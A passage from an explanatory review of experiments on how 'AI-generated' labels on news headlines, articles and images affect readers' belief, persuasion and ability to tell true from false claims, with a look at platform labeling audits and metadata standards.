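A control group saw no labels. Another group saw "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" on every AI headline. Two further groups saw the imperfect labeling that a real platform would produce. In both, half of the AI headlines had no label, and in one, half of the human headlines were also wrongly labeled as AI. A fifth group saw no AI labels, but the false headlines were labeled as false.

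Altay and Gilardi found that the AI label lowered accuracy ratings of AI headlines by 0.21 points, about equally for true and false ones. It also lowered ratings of human headlines that wrongly carried it, by 0.18 points on accuracy and sharing combined. On the same combined measure, the "false" label lowered ratings of false headlines by 0.56 points. The overall effects were 2.66 percentage points for the AI label and 9.33 for the "false" label, so readers did not take "AI-generated" to mean "false". The AI label had no detectable effect on trust in the news or on the unlabeled headlines around it.

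Without labels, participants had rated ChatGPT's versions 0.23 points more accurate than the human originals. The label roughly cancelled this advantage from ChatGPT's wording. The effect on sharing was smaller and could be due to chance, but people were so reluctant to share anything (2.29 out of 6 on average) that their answers could not have dropped much.

### What the averages imply for d′ and c

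Altay and Gilardi published average ratings, not the share of people who believed each headline, so estimating d′ and c requires assumptions. In the control group, true headlines scored 1.32 points higher than false ones. The assumptions here are that these two averages are equally far from 3.5, the experiment's mean accuracy rating; that individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.4 points around each average; and that a rating above 3.5 counts as belief.

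| Label | True headlines believed | False headlines believed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 32% | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| "AI-generated" on true and false | 63% | 27% | 0.94 | +0.15 |
| "False" on false headlines only | 68% | 19% | 1.36 | +0.21 |

A different spread would change the size of these numbers but not their pattern, because d′ cannot change if both averages fall by the same amount and the spread stays the same. The AI label therefore produced a small amount of blanket skepticism. The shift in c is about half of what the warning above a video produced in the experiments by Ternovski and colleagues. The label may also have lowered d′ slightly, because belief in mislabeled human headlines tended to fall more when the headlines were true.

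The "false" label raised d′, a measure of how well readers told true headlines from false ones, because whoever attached it already knew which headlines were false. Readers became no better at judging headlines that nobody had checked.

The AI label could not have helped readers tell true headlines from false ones in this experiment, because half of the human-written headlines and half of the AI-written ones were true. On a platform where AI-made posts were mostly false, the same label would raise d′ across the whole feed. If a feed contains 200 labeled posts and 180 of them are accurate, a label this strong stops readers from believing about ten true posts for every false one.

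### The assumption of full automation

"AI-generated" can mean anything from a spelling check to an article that no person has read. Altay and Gilardi suspected that readers assume the extreme case, and their second experiment, with about 3,000 Americans and Britons in March 2024, tested this with ten of the stories. One group saw no labels and another saw labels without explanation. Three more groups read a definition first:

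- A journalist chose the topic and wrote the article, and AI improved its clarity and style.
- A journalist chose the topic, and AI wrote a first draft from the journalist's sources.
- AI chose the topic and wrote the whole article.

Compared with no label, the unexplained label lowered headline ratings by 0.10 points, and the label defined as full automation lowered them by 0.08. Labels with the two milder definitions had no detectable effect. Readers who got no explanation thus responded like readers who were told that AI did everything. When Altay and Gilardi asked people what the label means, respondents agreed most with "AI wrote the whole article" (5.11 on a 7-point scale) and least with the idea that AI had selected the topic (3.29). The suspicion is therefore more likely to come from AI writing than from AI topic selection, but the strongest definition included both, so the experiment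 cannot separate their effects.

The instructions probably enlarged the contrast. All participants first read that any AI-generated headlines would be labeled, so people in the control group, who saw no labels, had good reason to conclude that humans had written everything. The experiment therefore compared AI authorship with presumed human authorship. Readers of unlabeled text on a real platform have no such assurance.

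A label's wording can help explain how AI was used. Merle, Krueger and Schneider compared several kinds of disclosure in *Are all uses of AI created equal?* (2026). People found messages labeled AI-generated less credible than those labeled AI-assisted or AI-influenced, according to Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure*.

Altay and Gilardi conclude that platforms should explain what their labels mean. This would protect accurate journalism that used AI for polishing, but it would not help readers recognise false headlines, because a reassuring definition raises belief in true and false headlines alike. It moves c back toward its starting value and leaves d′ unchanged. Information about a story's evidence might help more. Altay and Gilardi mention an experiment by Toff and Simon in which the label's effect on trust was much smaller when readers saw a list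 of the sources the AI had used. Readers can check such a list, and it would be hard to supply a good one for a fabricated story.

### Judging a text accurate and agreeing with it

Most participants in such experiments are volunteers on paid survey sites. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) instead used a panel recruited from a random sample of British addresses. In mid-2024, 3,861 adults read an article about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, on a page that resembled the BBC News website. For half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and the line "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence."

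Readers of the labeled version were less confident in the article's accuracy, by 0.163 points on a 5-point scale. They were also slightly less interested in learning more about the policy. The label did not change their support for basic income or their concern about misinformation in online news. The experiment included no false article, so it cannot show whether the label changed d′. The article described a real pilot scheme in Wales, so the label reduced belief in largely accurate material.

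Wang and colleagues also varied the article itself and found that the version whose accuracy readers had less confidence in was more persuasive. Some participants read a one-sided case for basic income, and others read a version with arguments on both sides. Compared with readers of the balanced version, those who read the one-sided article were 0.101 points less confident in its accuracy but 0.306 points more supportive of the policy.

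Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) measured persuasion directly in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. Their 1,601 American participants rated their support for one of four little-discussed policies from 0 to 100 before and after reading a message in favor of it. The policies concerned geoengineering, imported drugs, pay for college athletes and the legal liability of social media platforms. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the messages, and the researchers corrected its factual errors. They told some participants that the author was an "expert AI model", told others that it was a human policy expert, and gave the rest no information about the author.

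The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. Readers who saw the AI label moved 0.11 points more than those who saw no label, and 1.04 points less than those who believed an expert had written the text. Both differences could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the comparison with no label rules out the AI label reducing the effect by more than 1.73 points, just under a fifth of the average effect. In the AI-label group, 94.6% believed that AI had written the text, so most had noticed the label.

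Gallegos and colleagues found that labels changed neither how persuasive the messages were nor how accurate people thought they were. Altay and Gilardi found that labels lowered perceived accuracy, so the choice of question explains only part of the disagreement between the two studies. The wording of the label may explain more. Gallegos and colleagues described the author as an expert AI model trained in American policy, which suggests competence rather than careless automation. They acknowledge that the null result could come from how people see AI, how they see expertise, or both. The label also changed fewer minds about authorship than it would have if everyone had assumed a human author, because among people who saw no label, 31% already thought AI had written the message and 39% thought a human had.

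The messages may have been unusually resistant to labels. GPT-4o argued from evidence and expert opinion, as Gallegos and colleagues explained in a 2025 preprint, and such arguments can persuade people regardless of who makes them. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes experiments in which labels did reduce persuasion. Ji and Zhang found that an "AI-written" label weakened texts correcting health misinformation, although strong arguments made up for part of the loss. Ballot and colleagues had 554 people discuss COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a chatbot. The conversations reduced belief in the theories, especially among participants who thought they were talking to a human. In these cases the label weakened messages meant to correct falsehoods, which is the opposite of what most lawmakers intend.

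### Labels that readers overlook

A label can also fail because readers don't notice it. In *Perceptions of AI-generated informational texts and effects of the source*, König, Podszun and colleagues gave German adults a short text on diets, dietary supplements or snacks, written by ChatGPT and checked by a nutritional scientist. For about half of the 774 people analysed, the text included a note that ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence, had written it. Hedrih (2026), in *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings*, reports that only about 42% of this group (159 people) later said the text had mentioned a source. Of those, 85% correctly named ChatGPT or AI, which is about 35% of everyone who received the note.

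Readers of the labeled texts rated them 5.21 out of 7 for trustworthiness, against 5.38 for the others. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.061). König and colleagues concluded that readers often overlook information about sources, that it rarely influences them when they see it, and that the German public accepts chatbots as a source of nutrition advice. The results are also consistent with a loss of trust, because the estimated difference, as a share of each rating scale's full range, is not far from those in experiments that found a significant loss.

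| Experiment | Rating | Change with the AI label, as share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Altay and Gilardi, 2023 | Accuracy of AI headlines | −4.2% |
| Altay and Gilardi, 2024 | Accuracy of AI headlines | −2.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | Confidence in an article's accuracy | −4.1% |
| König and colleagues | Trustworthiness of nutrition texts | −2.8% (could be chance) |
| Gallegos and colleagues | Support for a policy | +0.1% (could be chance) |

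If a note that readers overlook has no effect, the German difference of 0.17 points must come entirely from the 42% who noticed it, which would make the difference among them about 0.4 points, or nearly 7% of the scale. The true share of noticers may be higher, because participants answered the question about the source only after rating the text and drafting a WhatsApp message about it, and some may have forgotten the note by then. Either way, the experiment is weak evidence that labels make no difference to people who read them. Hedrih also reports that those who noticed were somewhat less willing to share the text than those who did not, but that comparison is not randomized, since people with more education and nutrition knowledge were more likely to identify AI as the source.

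The WhatsApp messages show how easily a disclosure is lost when people pass information on. Of the 569 people who wrote one, only 17 mentioned that the information came from AI. Friends who received the other messages would have learned about diets or snacks without being told it came from AI.

A more prominent label would have a larger effect, but it would further reduce belief in true text as well as false. Hiding the label is also risky. Long, Oyewole and colleagues (2025) found that disclosing AI use in public health messages lowered the messages' credibility, and lowered it more when the disclosure came later instead of with the message. A reader who misses a small label and later learns that AI was used may react the same way.

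Inattention cannot explain the result of Gallegos and colleagues, because their participants knew who had supposedly written the message. Inattention also fits poorly with the British experiment, where a line at the very end of the article lowered confidence in it.

### AI as careless or as objective

People may picture different things when they see an AI label. Those who imagine unsupervised software producing articles will expect errors. Others think of AI as neutral and good with facts, an assumption communication researchers call the machine heuristic. In theory, the first idea should raise c and the second should lower it.

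Wang and colleagues came close to testing this. Before the article, a random half of their participants read a short neutral text explaining that generative AI can write like a human and that news media had started using it to help produce reports. The label lowered confidence by about 0.083 points among participants who read this introduction, compared with 0.243 points among those who did not, although Wang and colleagues had expected the introduction to make the label more damaging. They suggest that it made AI seem more normal, at a time when 53% of those asked had heard little or nothing about AI. The phrase "help produce" may also have worked like Altay and Gilardi's milder definitions, by implying that journalists were still involved.

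Part of this improvement came from lower confidence in the unlabeled article. After the introduction, readers of the labeled article regained about 0.107 points of confidence, but readers of the unlabeled article lost 0.053. That loss could be due to chance in the main analysis, which weights the sample to match the British population. Without the weights, the loss is 0.116 points, is statistically significant, and accounts for half of the narrowing. An explanation of AI can therefore narrow the gap between labeled and unlabeled text partly by making people warier of unlabeled text, much like the general warnings about deepfakes.

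In an experiment in China in the spring of 2024, 433 participants each rated the credibility of eight posts about food safety and disease prevention on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers took health claims from an official Chinese site that debunks rumors and had GPT-4 turn them into posts in the style of Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X. Four posts were accurate and four repeated the rumors. A random selection of the posts carried a red notice at the top: "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI."

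The notice lowered the credibility of accurate posts by 0.21 points, in line with the other experiments, but raised the credibility of false posts by about 0.71 points. Without the notice, readers rated accurate posts 0.84 points above false ones. With it, they rated false posts 0.09 points above accurate ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The following figures are a rough conversion to d′ and c, assuming a standard deviation of one point and a cut-off midway between the averages for unlabeled posts.

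| Posts | True believed | False believed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the notice | 66% | 34% | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| With the notice | 58% | 62% | −0.09 | −0.25 |

This is a loss of discernment, because d′ fell to about zero. Blanket skepticism would have left d′ unchanged and raised c, but c moved toward belief. In a feed of 900 true posts and 100 false ones, all with the notice, readers would believe about 71 fewer true posts and about 28 more false ones. The notice would make their beliefs less accurate whatever the mix of true and false posts.

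The researchers propose that the notice made false posts seem objective and factual. They suggest it hurt the credibility of accurate posts because people often see AI as cold and mechanical, and the value of those posts lay in their explanations. Their measurements of attitudes to AI only partly support this account. On food safety, the notice raised the credibility of false posts by 1.42 points among people with relatively few negative views of AI and by 0.69 among those with many. It lowered the credibility of accurate posts by 0.19 and 0.44 points respectively. Dislike of AI thus lowered belief in both kinds of post, as greater caution would. But if readers saw machines as objective, the notice should have raised the credibility of accurate posts too, and it did not.

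A simpler possibility is that some readers who saw the notice judged the source instead of the post. If they gave all AI text roughly the same middling score, ratings would fall for true posts and rise for false ones. That would explain why labeled true and false posts received nearly equal ratings, although the experiment did not test the idea directly. The choice of posts also left room for this effect. The researchers kept only false posts that pretest readers had rated between 1.5 and 2.5 and accurate posts they had rated above 3.5, so both had further to move toward the middle of the scale than away from it.

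Altay and Gilardi found nothing like this with 16 headlines, and the rise in belief in false posts, 18% of the scale, is about four times as large as any label effect in the table above. The Chinese study attributes the contrast with Western results to more favorable views of AI in China. The samples are not closely comparable, since more than half of the Chinese participants were in their twenties and 85% had a university degree. The effect also seems to have come mostly from food safety, where the notice raised belief in false posts by about 1.05 points among participants with an average attitude to AI. Only two of the false posts were about food, so a single unusual post could have produced much of the result. The researchers found no significant differences between posts, but a check on eight posts could easily miss them.

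## AI labels on images beside true and false claims

Platforms and lawmakers have aimed their labeling rules more at pictures and video than at text. A picture seems to prove a claim in a way a headline doesn't, so an AI label on the picture takes away what looked like evidence. Readers may then weigh the claim more carefully, or they may reject it just because the picture is artificial.

### Labels on images that were all misleading

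Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, tested several labels on 7,579 Americans in two experiments in late 2023. Each participant saw one social media post with an image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as both AI-generated and misleading. Some posts implied that Donald Trump had confronted police officers during an arrest in New York, or that Joe Biden had converted to Buddhism. After unrelated tasks to distract them from the post, participants rated their belief in its claim on a five-point scale.

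The first experiment compared an unlabeled post with posts carrying one of four labels, which described the image as generated with AI, as artificial and digitally altered, as manipulated or fabricated, or as "False" according to independent fact-checkers. On average, the labels lowered belief by 0.21 standard deviations. The plain AI label lowered it by 0.14, the "Manipulated" label by 0.27 and the "False" label by 0.23, although the gap between the AI and "False" labels could be due to chance. The AI label's effect is close to the roughly 0.15 standard deviations Altay and Gilardi found for headlines.

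In the second experiment, the label gave the image's origin, warned that it "could mislead people", or did both. The average drop was 0.25 standard deviations, and the largest drop, 0.34, came from a label that combined AI origin with the warning. In both experiments, the plain AI label had no detectable effect on whether people said they would share, like or comment on the post.

These results don't show whether the labels improved anyone's judgment, because every image was AI-made and every post was misleading. Without true posts for comparison, the drop in belief could reflect better discernment or only more caution. Wittenberg and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and call for research on content that isn't misleading, since platforms label all the AI images they detect.

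In the second experiment, participants rated the plain AI label as more helpful for working out whether the content was true than the label warning that the content could mislead people, by 0.21 standard deviations. The AI label gave no information about truth, so these participants must have been drawing their own conclusions from the image's origin.

### Crossing the image with the claim

Höltervennhoff and colleagues designed an experiment that could settle the matter. In April 2025, they showed 1,354 people, about half in the United States and half in the European Union, 24 posts made up of an image and a caption. Six posts fell into each combination of a human-made or AI-generated image with a true or false claim:

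- **Human-made image, true claim:** a photograph of cars piled up in the streets of Valencia after heavy rain.
- **Human-made image, false claim:** a photograph of litter in Hyde Park, with a caption blaming climate protesters who had not left it there.
- **AI-generated image, true claim:** a picture of Paris streets full of garbage, with a caption about a real strike by garbage collectors.
- **AI-generated image, false claim:** a picture of Disneyland under water, supposedly after Hurricane Milton.

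For each post, participants answered a yes-or-no question about the event, such as whether cars had piled up in Valencia, and rated how sure they were.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues took most of their material from fact-checking sites and could not find enough posts of the third kind, true claims illustrated with AI images. They therefore made six posts by rewriting the captions of false posts with AI images so that the claims were true.

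The experiment had three groups. The control group saw no labels. In the labeling group, every AI image was marked "AI-generated" in the top-right corner, whether the claim was true or false. In the mislabeling group, two of the six posts of each kind were labeled incorrectly, so some AI images had no label and some photographs had one. Before starting, the control group read that some posts on the platform contained AI images, and the other two groups read that the platform used a system to label them. Because all three groups knew that AI images were present, the comparison mostly isolates the effect of the labels from that of general awareness of AI.

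### Three predictions

Höltervennhoff and colleagues registered three predictions before collecting data. The most hopeful was that labels would remind people to think about truth, and so make them more accurate on every kind of post. A narrower version was that this would happen only on labeled posts. The third was that people would judge truth by the label, calling posts with labeled images false and the others true.

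The first and third predictions differ most clearly on two kinds of post, true claims beside AI images and false claims beside photographs. Thinking harder about truth should improve accuracy on both, while judging by the label should reduce it. The table compares these predictions with the results for the labeling and mislabeling groups combined. Accuracy is the share of people who believed a true claim or disbelieved a false one.

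| Image | Claim | If people think about truth | If people judge by the label | Accuracy with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | False | Higher | Higher | 84.9%, up from 82.1% |
| AI-generated | True | Higher | Lower | Down about 4 points |
| Human-made | False | Higher | Lower | About 59%, down from about 62% |
| Human-made | True | Higher | Higher | No detectable change |

The figures marked "about" are estimates from the overall rates, and rounding could shift them by a point or two. Participants believed 43% of true claims without labels and 41% with them, and they believed 28% of false claims in both cases. Belief in false claims beside AI images fell by 2.8 points, so belief in false claims beside photographs must have risen by about as much to leave the overall rate unchanged. All three changes in the table were statistically significant.

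Three of the four results match the prediction that people judge by the label. The exception is true claims beside photographs, which people were predicted to believe more often but did not. Labels did not improve people's judgment even of the posts that carried them, because people rejected more of the true claims beside AI images as well as more of the false ones.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues calculate that labels would slightly raise the number of people who recognize a false claim beside an AI image, from 821 to 849 out of 1,000. People doubted most of these claims even without labels, so there was little room for improvement. The claims included a giant octopus off Bali and Keanu Reeves playing Bob Marley. Labels may matter more for pictures that people can't recognize as artificial. In Pavão's *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), 165 people tried to tell photographs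 from carefully chosen Midjourney images and were right only 54% of the time.

### Discernment, caution and confidence

Average discernment (d′) was 0.41 in the two groups that saw labels and 0.47 in the control group, a barely significant difference (p = 0.046). People who saw labels believed fewer true claims and just as many false ones.

This is weak evidence that labels do harm. The difference is a twentieth of a standard deviation on the measure Höltervennhoff and colleagues used. Their second analysis, which allowed for accuracy varying between posts and between people, found that labels had no significant effect on the difference in accuracy between true and false claims (p = 0.10). The evidence against a benefit is stronger, because a study of more than 1,300 people would probably have detected a sizeable improvement, and the estimate was in the direction of harm.

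The criterion c was 0.47 overall and did not change significantly with labels. Participants were thus already wary without labels, and believed fewer than half of the true claims. The choice of posts probably explains part of this, because most of the true claims came from fact-checking sites, and people tend to check true claims when they sound false. The true claims included that Kim Jong Un had ridden a roller coaster with a British diplomat and that an Australian marsupial glows under ultraviolet light. The instructions also asked participants to "identify posts containing false claims". People reading ordinary news would presumably start out more trusting.

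Labels also had no detectable effect on how confident people were in their answers, although the labels changed some of those answers.

### Reliance on the label

These averages show a slight loss of discernment and almost no other effect. But the average c can stay the same when people become warier of some posts and more trusting of others. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Höltervennhoff and colleagues therefore calculated c separately for posts with AI images and posts with photographs. The labeled groups were more cautious than the control group about AI images and less cautious about photographs (p < 0.001 for the contrast).

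Based on the estimated rates in the table, c rose by roughly 0.1 on posts with AI images and fell by roughly 0.04 on posts with photographs. These changes partly cancel out, so the average barely moved. Discernment within each kind of post changed by less than 0.1.

This is a third possible outcome, beside better discernment and blanket skepticism, called reliance on the label. People treat a post's origin as evidence about its truth. They demand more before they believe a labeled post and less before they believe an unlabeled one, but they become no better at telling true from false within either group. Blanket skepticism would have raised c for both groups. To detect reliance, researchers must calculate c separately for labeled and unlabeled posts, and the experiment must include true and false posts of each kind.

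In Koltermann's *Transparency Is Not the Same as Truth* (2026), an article from the CISPA research center in Germany, where several of the researchers work, Höltervennhoff suggests that AI labels may trigger general skepticism, making people more cautious but not necessarily more accurate. That describes what happened with AI images, but general skepticism cannot explain why people became less cautious with photographs.

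Höltervennhoff and colleagues offer several explanations. People may mistake the AI label for a fact-check and assume that the platform has found nothing wrong with unlabeled posts. They may focus so much on spotting AI that they overlook older tricks, such as a real photograph with a false caption. Many people also dislike AI content, and half of the study's 18 focus group participants said they would view a labeled post more negatively. Others may see no good reason for a true news story to use an AI-generated picture.

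*Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a paper on AI disclosure in social media feeds, reports that Li and Lu found people responded better to AI-generated news images when the publisher explained that the images protected someone's privacy than when it cited cost or merely disclosed the use of AI. The generated images still lowered trust in the organization compared with photographs. A charity that illustrates a true story about abuse with an artificial face to protect the victim might therefore still lose some of its readers' trust.

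Höltervennhoff and colleagues' data clearly show that people rely on labels, but their conclusion that people over-rely on them depends on the design. As in Altay and Gilardi's experiment, the label gave no information about whether a claim was true. If AI images accompany false claims more often than true ones on real platforms, doubting labeled posts there is reasonable, yet it counts as a mistake in the experiment. Höltervennhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their equal proportions don't reflect a realistic feed.

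Their sample is another limitation. All participants came from Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money. More than half were under 35, and those who placed themselves on the political left outnumbered those on the right by about two to one. The effects looked somewhat stronger among Americans than among Europeans, but the differences were not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

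### Missing and mistaken labels

Labeling errors do more harm when people rely on the labels. In the mislabeling group, a third of the AI images had no label, and this group rejected fewer of both the false and the true claims beside AI images than the group with correct labels. For claims beside photographs, the two groups did not differ significantly, although Höltervennhoff and colleagues had expected a difference.

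A rough calculation from the published test statistics suggests that the group with correct labels rejected about 87% of false claims beside AI images, and the mislabeling group about 83%. The control group rejected 82.1%. Leaving out a third of the labels thus seems to have removed most of their benefit.

This could happen in two ways. The absence of a label may have reassured people, so they believed false claims beside unlabeled AI images more readily than they would have on a platform without labels. Höltervennhoff and colleagues read the result this way. Or people may have noticed obvious AI images without labels and stopped trusting the labels that were there. The comparison pools all six posts of each kind, so it cannot separate the two explanations. Separate comparisons for the four labeled posts and the two unlabeled posts would do so.

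It is also uncertain why the errors had no clear effect on photographs. Höltervennhoff and colleagues think mislabeling may matter more for AI images than for human-made ones. But labels had only a small effect on belief in claims beside photographs to begin with, and a change in that effect would have been hard to detect when only two of six photographs were mislabeled.

The opinions participants gave afterwards did not match their behavior well. In the group with correct labels, 67.3% thought they had noticed AI images without a label, although there were none, and 48.9% thought some human-made images had been wrongly labeled. The questions may have suggested these errors to them. Most participants also expected users to lose trust in a labeling system if they noticed even occasional errors. Yet the labels influenced their answers, and 75.7% wanted to see labels on real platforms.

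When asked which kind of error is worse, 47.5% of respondents said both are equally bad, 33.6% chose missing labels and 17.4% chose labels on human-made images. A missing label can help a fake deceive people, and a mistaken one can discredit a true report or an honest photographer. Meta changed its label from "Made with AI" to "AI info" after photographers complained that it appeared on their pictures. In the focus groups, people worried that mistaken labels on historic photographs might make others doubt events such as the Holocaust.

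### When reliance on the label helps

An invented example shows when judging by the label makes people more accurate. On a platform without labels, readers believe 60% of true posts and 40% of false ones, which gives a d′ of 0.51 and a c of 0. The platform then labels every AI image and no others. Readers become 20 percentage points less likely to believe a labeled post and 5 points more likely to believe an unlabeled one, whether or not the post is true.

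Readers are hardly better at telling true posts from false ones. They now believe 40% of true labeled posts and 20% of false ones, for a d′ of 0.59, and 65% of true unlabeled posts and 45% of false ones, for a d′ of 0.51. The small rise for labeled posts occurs because the z scale stretches differences near 0% and 100%. Readers' caution has changed much more, with c now at +0.55 for labeled posts and −0.13 for unlabeled ones.

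What happens across the whole feed depends on how many of the true posts and how many of the false posts have AI images.

| AI images among true posts | AI images among false posts | True posts believed | False posts believed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | No labels | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| 50% | 50% | 52.5% | 32.5% | 0.52 | +0.20 |
| 10% | 60% | 62.5% | 30% | 0.84 | +0.10 |
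| 30% | 10% | 57.5% | 42.5% | 0.38 | 0.00 |

In the first case with labels, AI images are equally common among true and false posts, as in the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues. Labels lower belief in both by 7.5 points, and d′ barely changes. The overall figures look like blanket skepticism, although readers now trust half the posts more.

In the next case, false posts are six times as likely as true ones to have an AI image. Readers believe more of the true posts and fewer of the false ones, and d′ rises by about two thirds. They can use the label to tell which posts are more likely to be false, though they have learned nothing about checking claims. Altay and Gilardi's "false" label worked in much the same way but was more reliable.

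In the last case, publishers often use AI pictures to illustrate accurate stories, while most people who spread falsehoods use old photographs with new captions. Labels then reduce d′ to 0.38. Because c is still 0, a researcher who measured only readers' overall caution would miss this drop.

With the numbers in the table, labels widen the gap between belief in true and false posts by 25 points times the share of false posts with AI images minus the share of true posts with them. If those shares are 60% and 10%, labels add 12.5 points to the original gap of 20. The 25 points are the fall in belief for labeled posts plus the rise for unlabeled ones, so a label that people react to more strongly does more good when AI images are more common in false posts and more harm when they are more common in true ones.

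Labels can help even if most labeled posts are true. Suppose a feed has 900 true posts and 100 false ones, and 10% of the true posts and 60% of the false ones have AI images. The platform will label 90 true posts and 60 false ones. A reader who knows only whether a post is labeled should give a labeled post a 60% chance of being true and an unlabeled post about 95%, compared with 90% for posts overall. Among the labeled posts in this feed, labels stop readers from believing 18 true posts and 12 false ones. Among the unlabeled posts, they lead readers to believe about 40 more true posts and 2 more false ones.

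The example also shows that the two reactions should differ in size. When AI images are a minority, a label is unusual and justifies a strong reaction, but its absence is normal and justifies only a slight rise in trust. Participants in the study by Höltervennhoff and colleagues changed their belief in false claims by about 3 points in both directions. But half of the images in that experiment were AI-generated, so people could notice the absence of a label as easily as a label. On a real feed, where labels are rarer, people may pay less attention to posts without them.

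The mix of true and false posts that carry labels can also change. If labels make AI images less convincing, people who want to deceive have a reason to avoid being labeled. They can use a real photograph with a false caption, or an AI image that the platform does not detect. Publishers of true stories have less reason to hide their use of AI, so over time labels could become more common on true posts relative to false ones. That would move the example from the third row of the table toward the last.

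### How often AI images accompany false claims

*What's the harm?* (October 2026), by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, reports that AI-generated false content makes up nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks. However, fact-checkers choose what to examine and may prefer fakes that are striking or spread widely.

Users of X can attach Community Notes, which add corrections or context to misleading posts. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) found that about 11% of these notes mention AI. This probably understates the share of notes about AI-made content, because only 60.6% of notes on AI-generated images mentioned AI, while 2 to 3% of notes on edited or miscaptioned images did. If those proportions held for all notes, about 15% would concern AI-made content. On both estimates, most of the false content that people have caught does not depend on AI, so an AI label would not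 mark it.

Fact-checkers also collect some AI content that is only slightly inaccurate. Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, written with the University of Westminster, analyzed 112 AI-made or AI-altered items from January 2025 to March 2026. It classed 94 as substantively false or misleading. The other 18, about one in six, were only narrowly inaccurate and did not leave people with a seriously wrong idea. The collection contains no accurate items, so it can't be used to estimate how often AI images accompany true claims.

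The share of AI images that accompany true claims is unknown. Höltervennhoff and colleagues had trouble finding true claims with AI images, which suggests that the share is low, but they searched mainly on fact-checking sites, which have little reason to discuss ordinary accurate posts. They note that most news agencies still forbid realistic AI pictures in news articles, while publishers increasingly use more abstract ones in place of stock photographs.

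Researchers who study whole platforms usually record how posts were made but not whether they are true. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), an audit of how platforms follow European labeling rules, identified 177 of 500 posts as fully or partly AI-generated or manipulated. Some of those posts came from searches for AI-related words, so the share in an ordinary feed is probably lower. An average of 9% of the posts found with keywords for risky topics carried an AI label.

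These figures can be combined with the reactions from the invented example for a rough estimate. Suppose that nine in ten posts are true, 9% of all posts carry an AI label, a quarter of the false posts are AI-made, and all of those are labeled. About 7% of the true posts must then carry a label too. Labels would raise d′ from 0.51 to about 0.62, a worthwhile gain but much smaller than in the favorable case.

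That assumes the labels reach every AI-made false post. If they reached only a third, about 8% of false posts and 9% of true posts would carry one, and d′ would not improve. The benefit depends on which posts receive a label, so a platform could have far more AI images among its false posts than among its true ones and still gain nothing. To estimate the effect on a real platform, researchers would need a random sample of posts that records each image's origin, its label and whether the accompanying claim is true.

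## Labels that cover only part of the AI content

In the favorable version of the invented image example, labels raised discernment (d′) from 0.51 to 0.84, but the platform labeled every AI image. Real platforms miss some. Readers who have seen a few labels may then take the absence of one as a sign that a picture is genuine, which researchers call the implied authenticity effect. If they do, labels lower belief in the AI images that carry them and raise belief in the AI images the platform missed.

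### Why labels go missing

A platform can identify an AI-made item through the uploader's disclosure, a mark the AI tool left in the file, or software that examines the item.

Uploaders who want to deceive have no reason to disclose AI use, and honest uploaders now have less reason to, because on some platforms they risk losing part of their audience. According to Compare the Cloud's *Seven Major Platforms Have Independently Moved to Demote AI-Generated Content*, LinkedIn began recommending "AI slop" less often in the summer of 2026, and Snapchat stopped recommending wholly AI-generated videos in its Spotlight feed.

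Marks in a file's metadata depend on AI companies and platforms using the same format. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, reports that they don't. OpenAI and Google write the mark into a C2PA record, while Meta's image generator uses an ordinary photo metadata field. LinkedIn reads the C2PA record but not the field, and Instagram seems to do the reverse. Pinterest reads both but cannot process the more complex version of C2PA that Google uses. A screenshot creates a new file with none of these marks.

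Detection software faces the same trade-off as a human reader. Suppose a detector separates AI images from photographs with a d′ of 2, far better than people manage. With its cut-off at the midpoint, it catches 84% of AI images but also labels 16% of photographs as AI. If the platform raises the cut-off so that only 1% of photographs are mislabeled, the detector catches just 37% of AI images and leaves the rest unlabeled.

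### How much the platforms label

In October 2025, Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, published 516 posts with AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube to test whether the platforms would label them. The platforms correctly labeled 169, about a third. Google and Meta often failed to label the output of their own tools. The only videos TikTok labeled were those made with its in-app tool.

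Indicator's second audit, in March 2026, used more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labeled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labeled 15 of 105, or 14%, and was the only platform that had not improved. LinkedIn and Pinterest missed the rest because of mismatched formats. LinkedIn recognized everything from Google and OpenAI but nothing from Meta, and Pinterest missed Google's files.

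This was an easy test, since the material came from large companies that have promised to mark their output. People can also use tools that leave no mark. On the other hand, ordinary creators sometimes label their own posts. AI Forensics, which audits platforms, examined search results and found labels on about half of the posts with AI imagery on TikTok and on 23% of those on Instagram, where it found only 13.

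### From "Made with AI" to "AI info"

Platforms also label the wrong content. Meta announced in April 2024 that it would put a "Made with AI" label on pictures created with AI tools, relying largely on metadata. Photographers and artists soon complained. Kill the DJ, a music and culture site, quoted a pixel artist who said his piece got the label even though he had placed every pixel by hand.

Leibowicz (2024), in *Lawmakers Push for AI Labels*, explains that photographers who used an AI tool for minor changes, such as extending a background, got the same Meta label as people who generated an entire picture. Meta changed the wording to "AI info" and suggested that its future labeling would depend partly on the amount of AI editing.

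The new wording contains no accusation, but it also gives readers less information. Leibowicz objects that the amount of editing is a poor guide to whether an item is misleading. In a fake video of Joe Biden cursing, a single AI-generated word could be enough to deceive people. Exempting light edits from labeling protects photographers, but it also leaves some deceptive items unlabeled among the genuine ones.

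### Headlines without a tag

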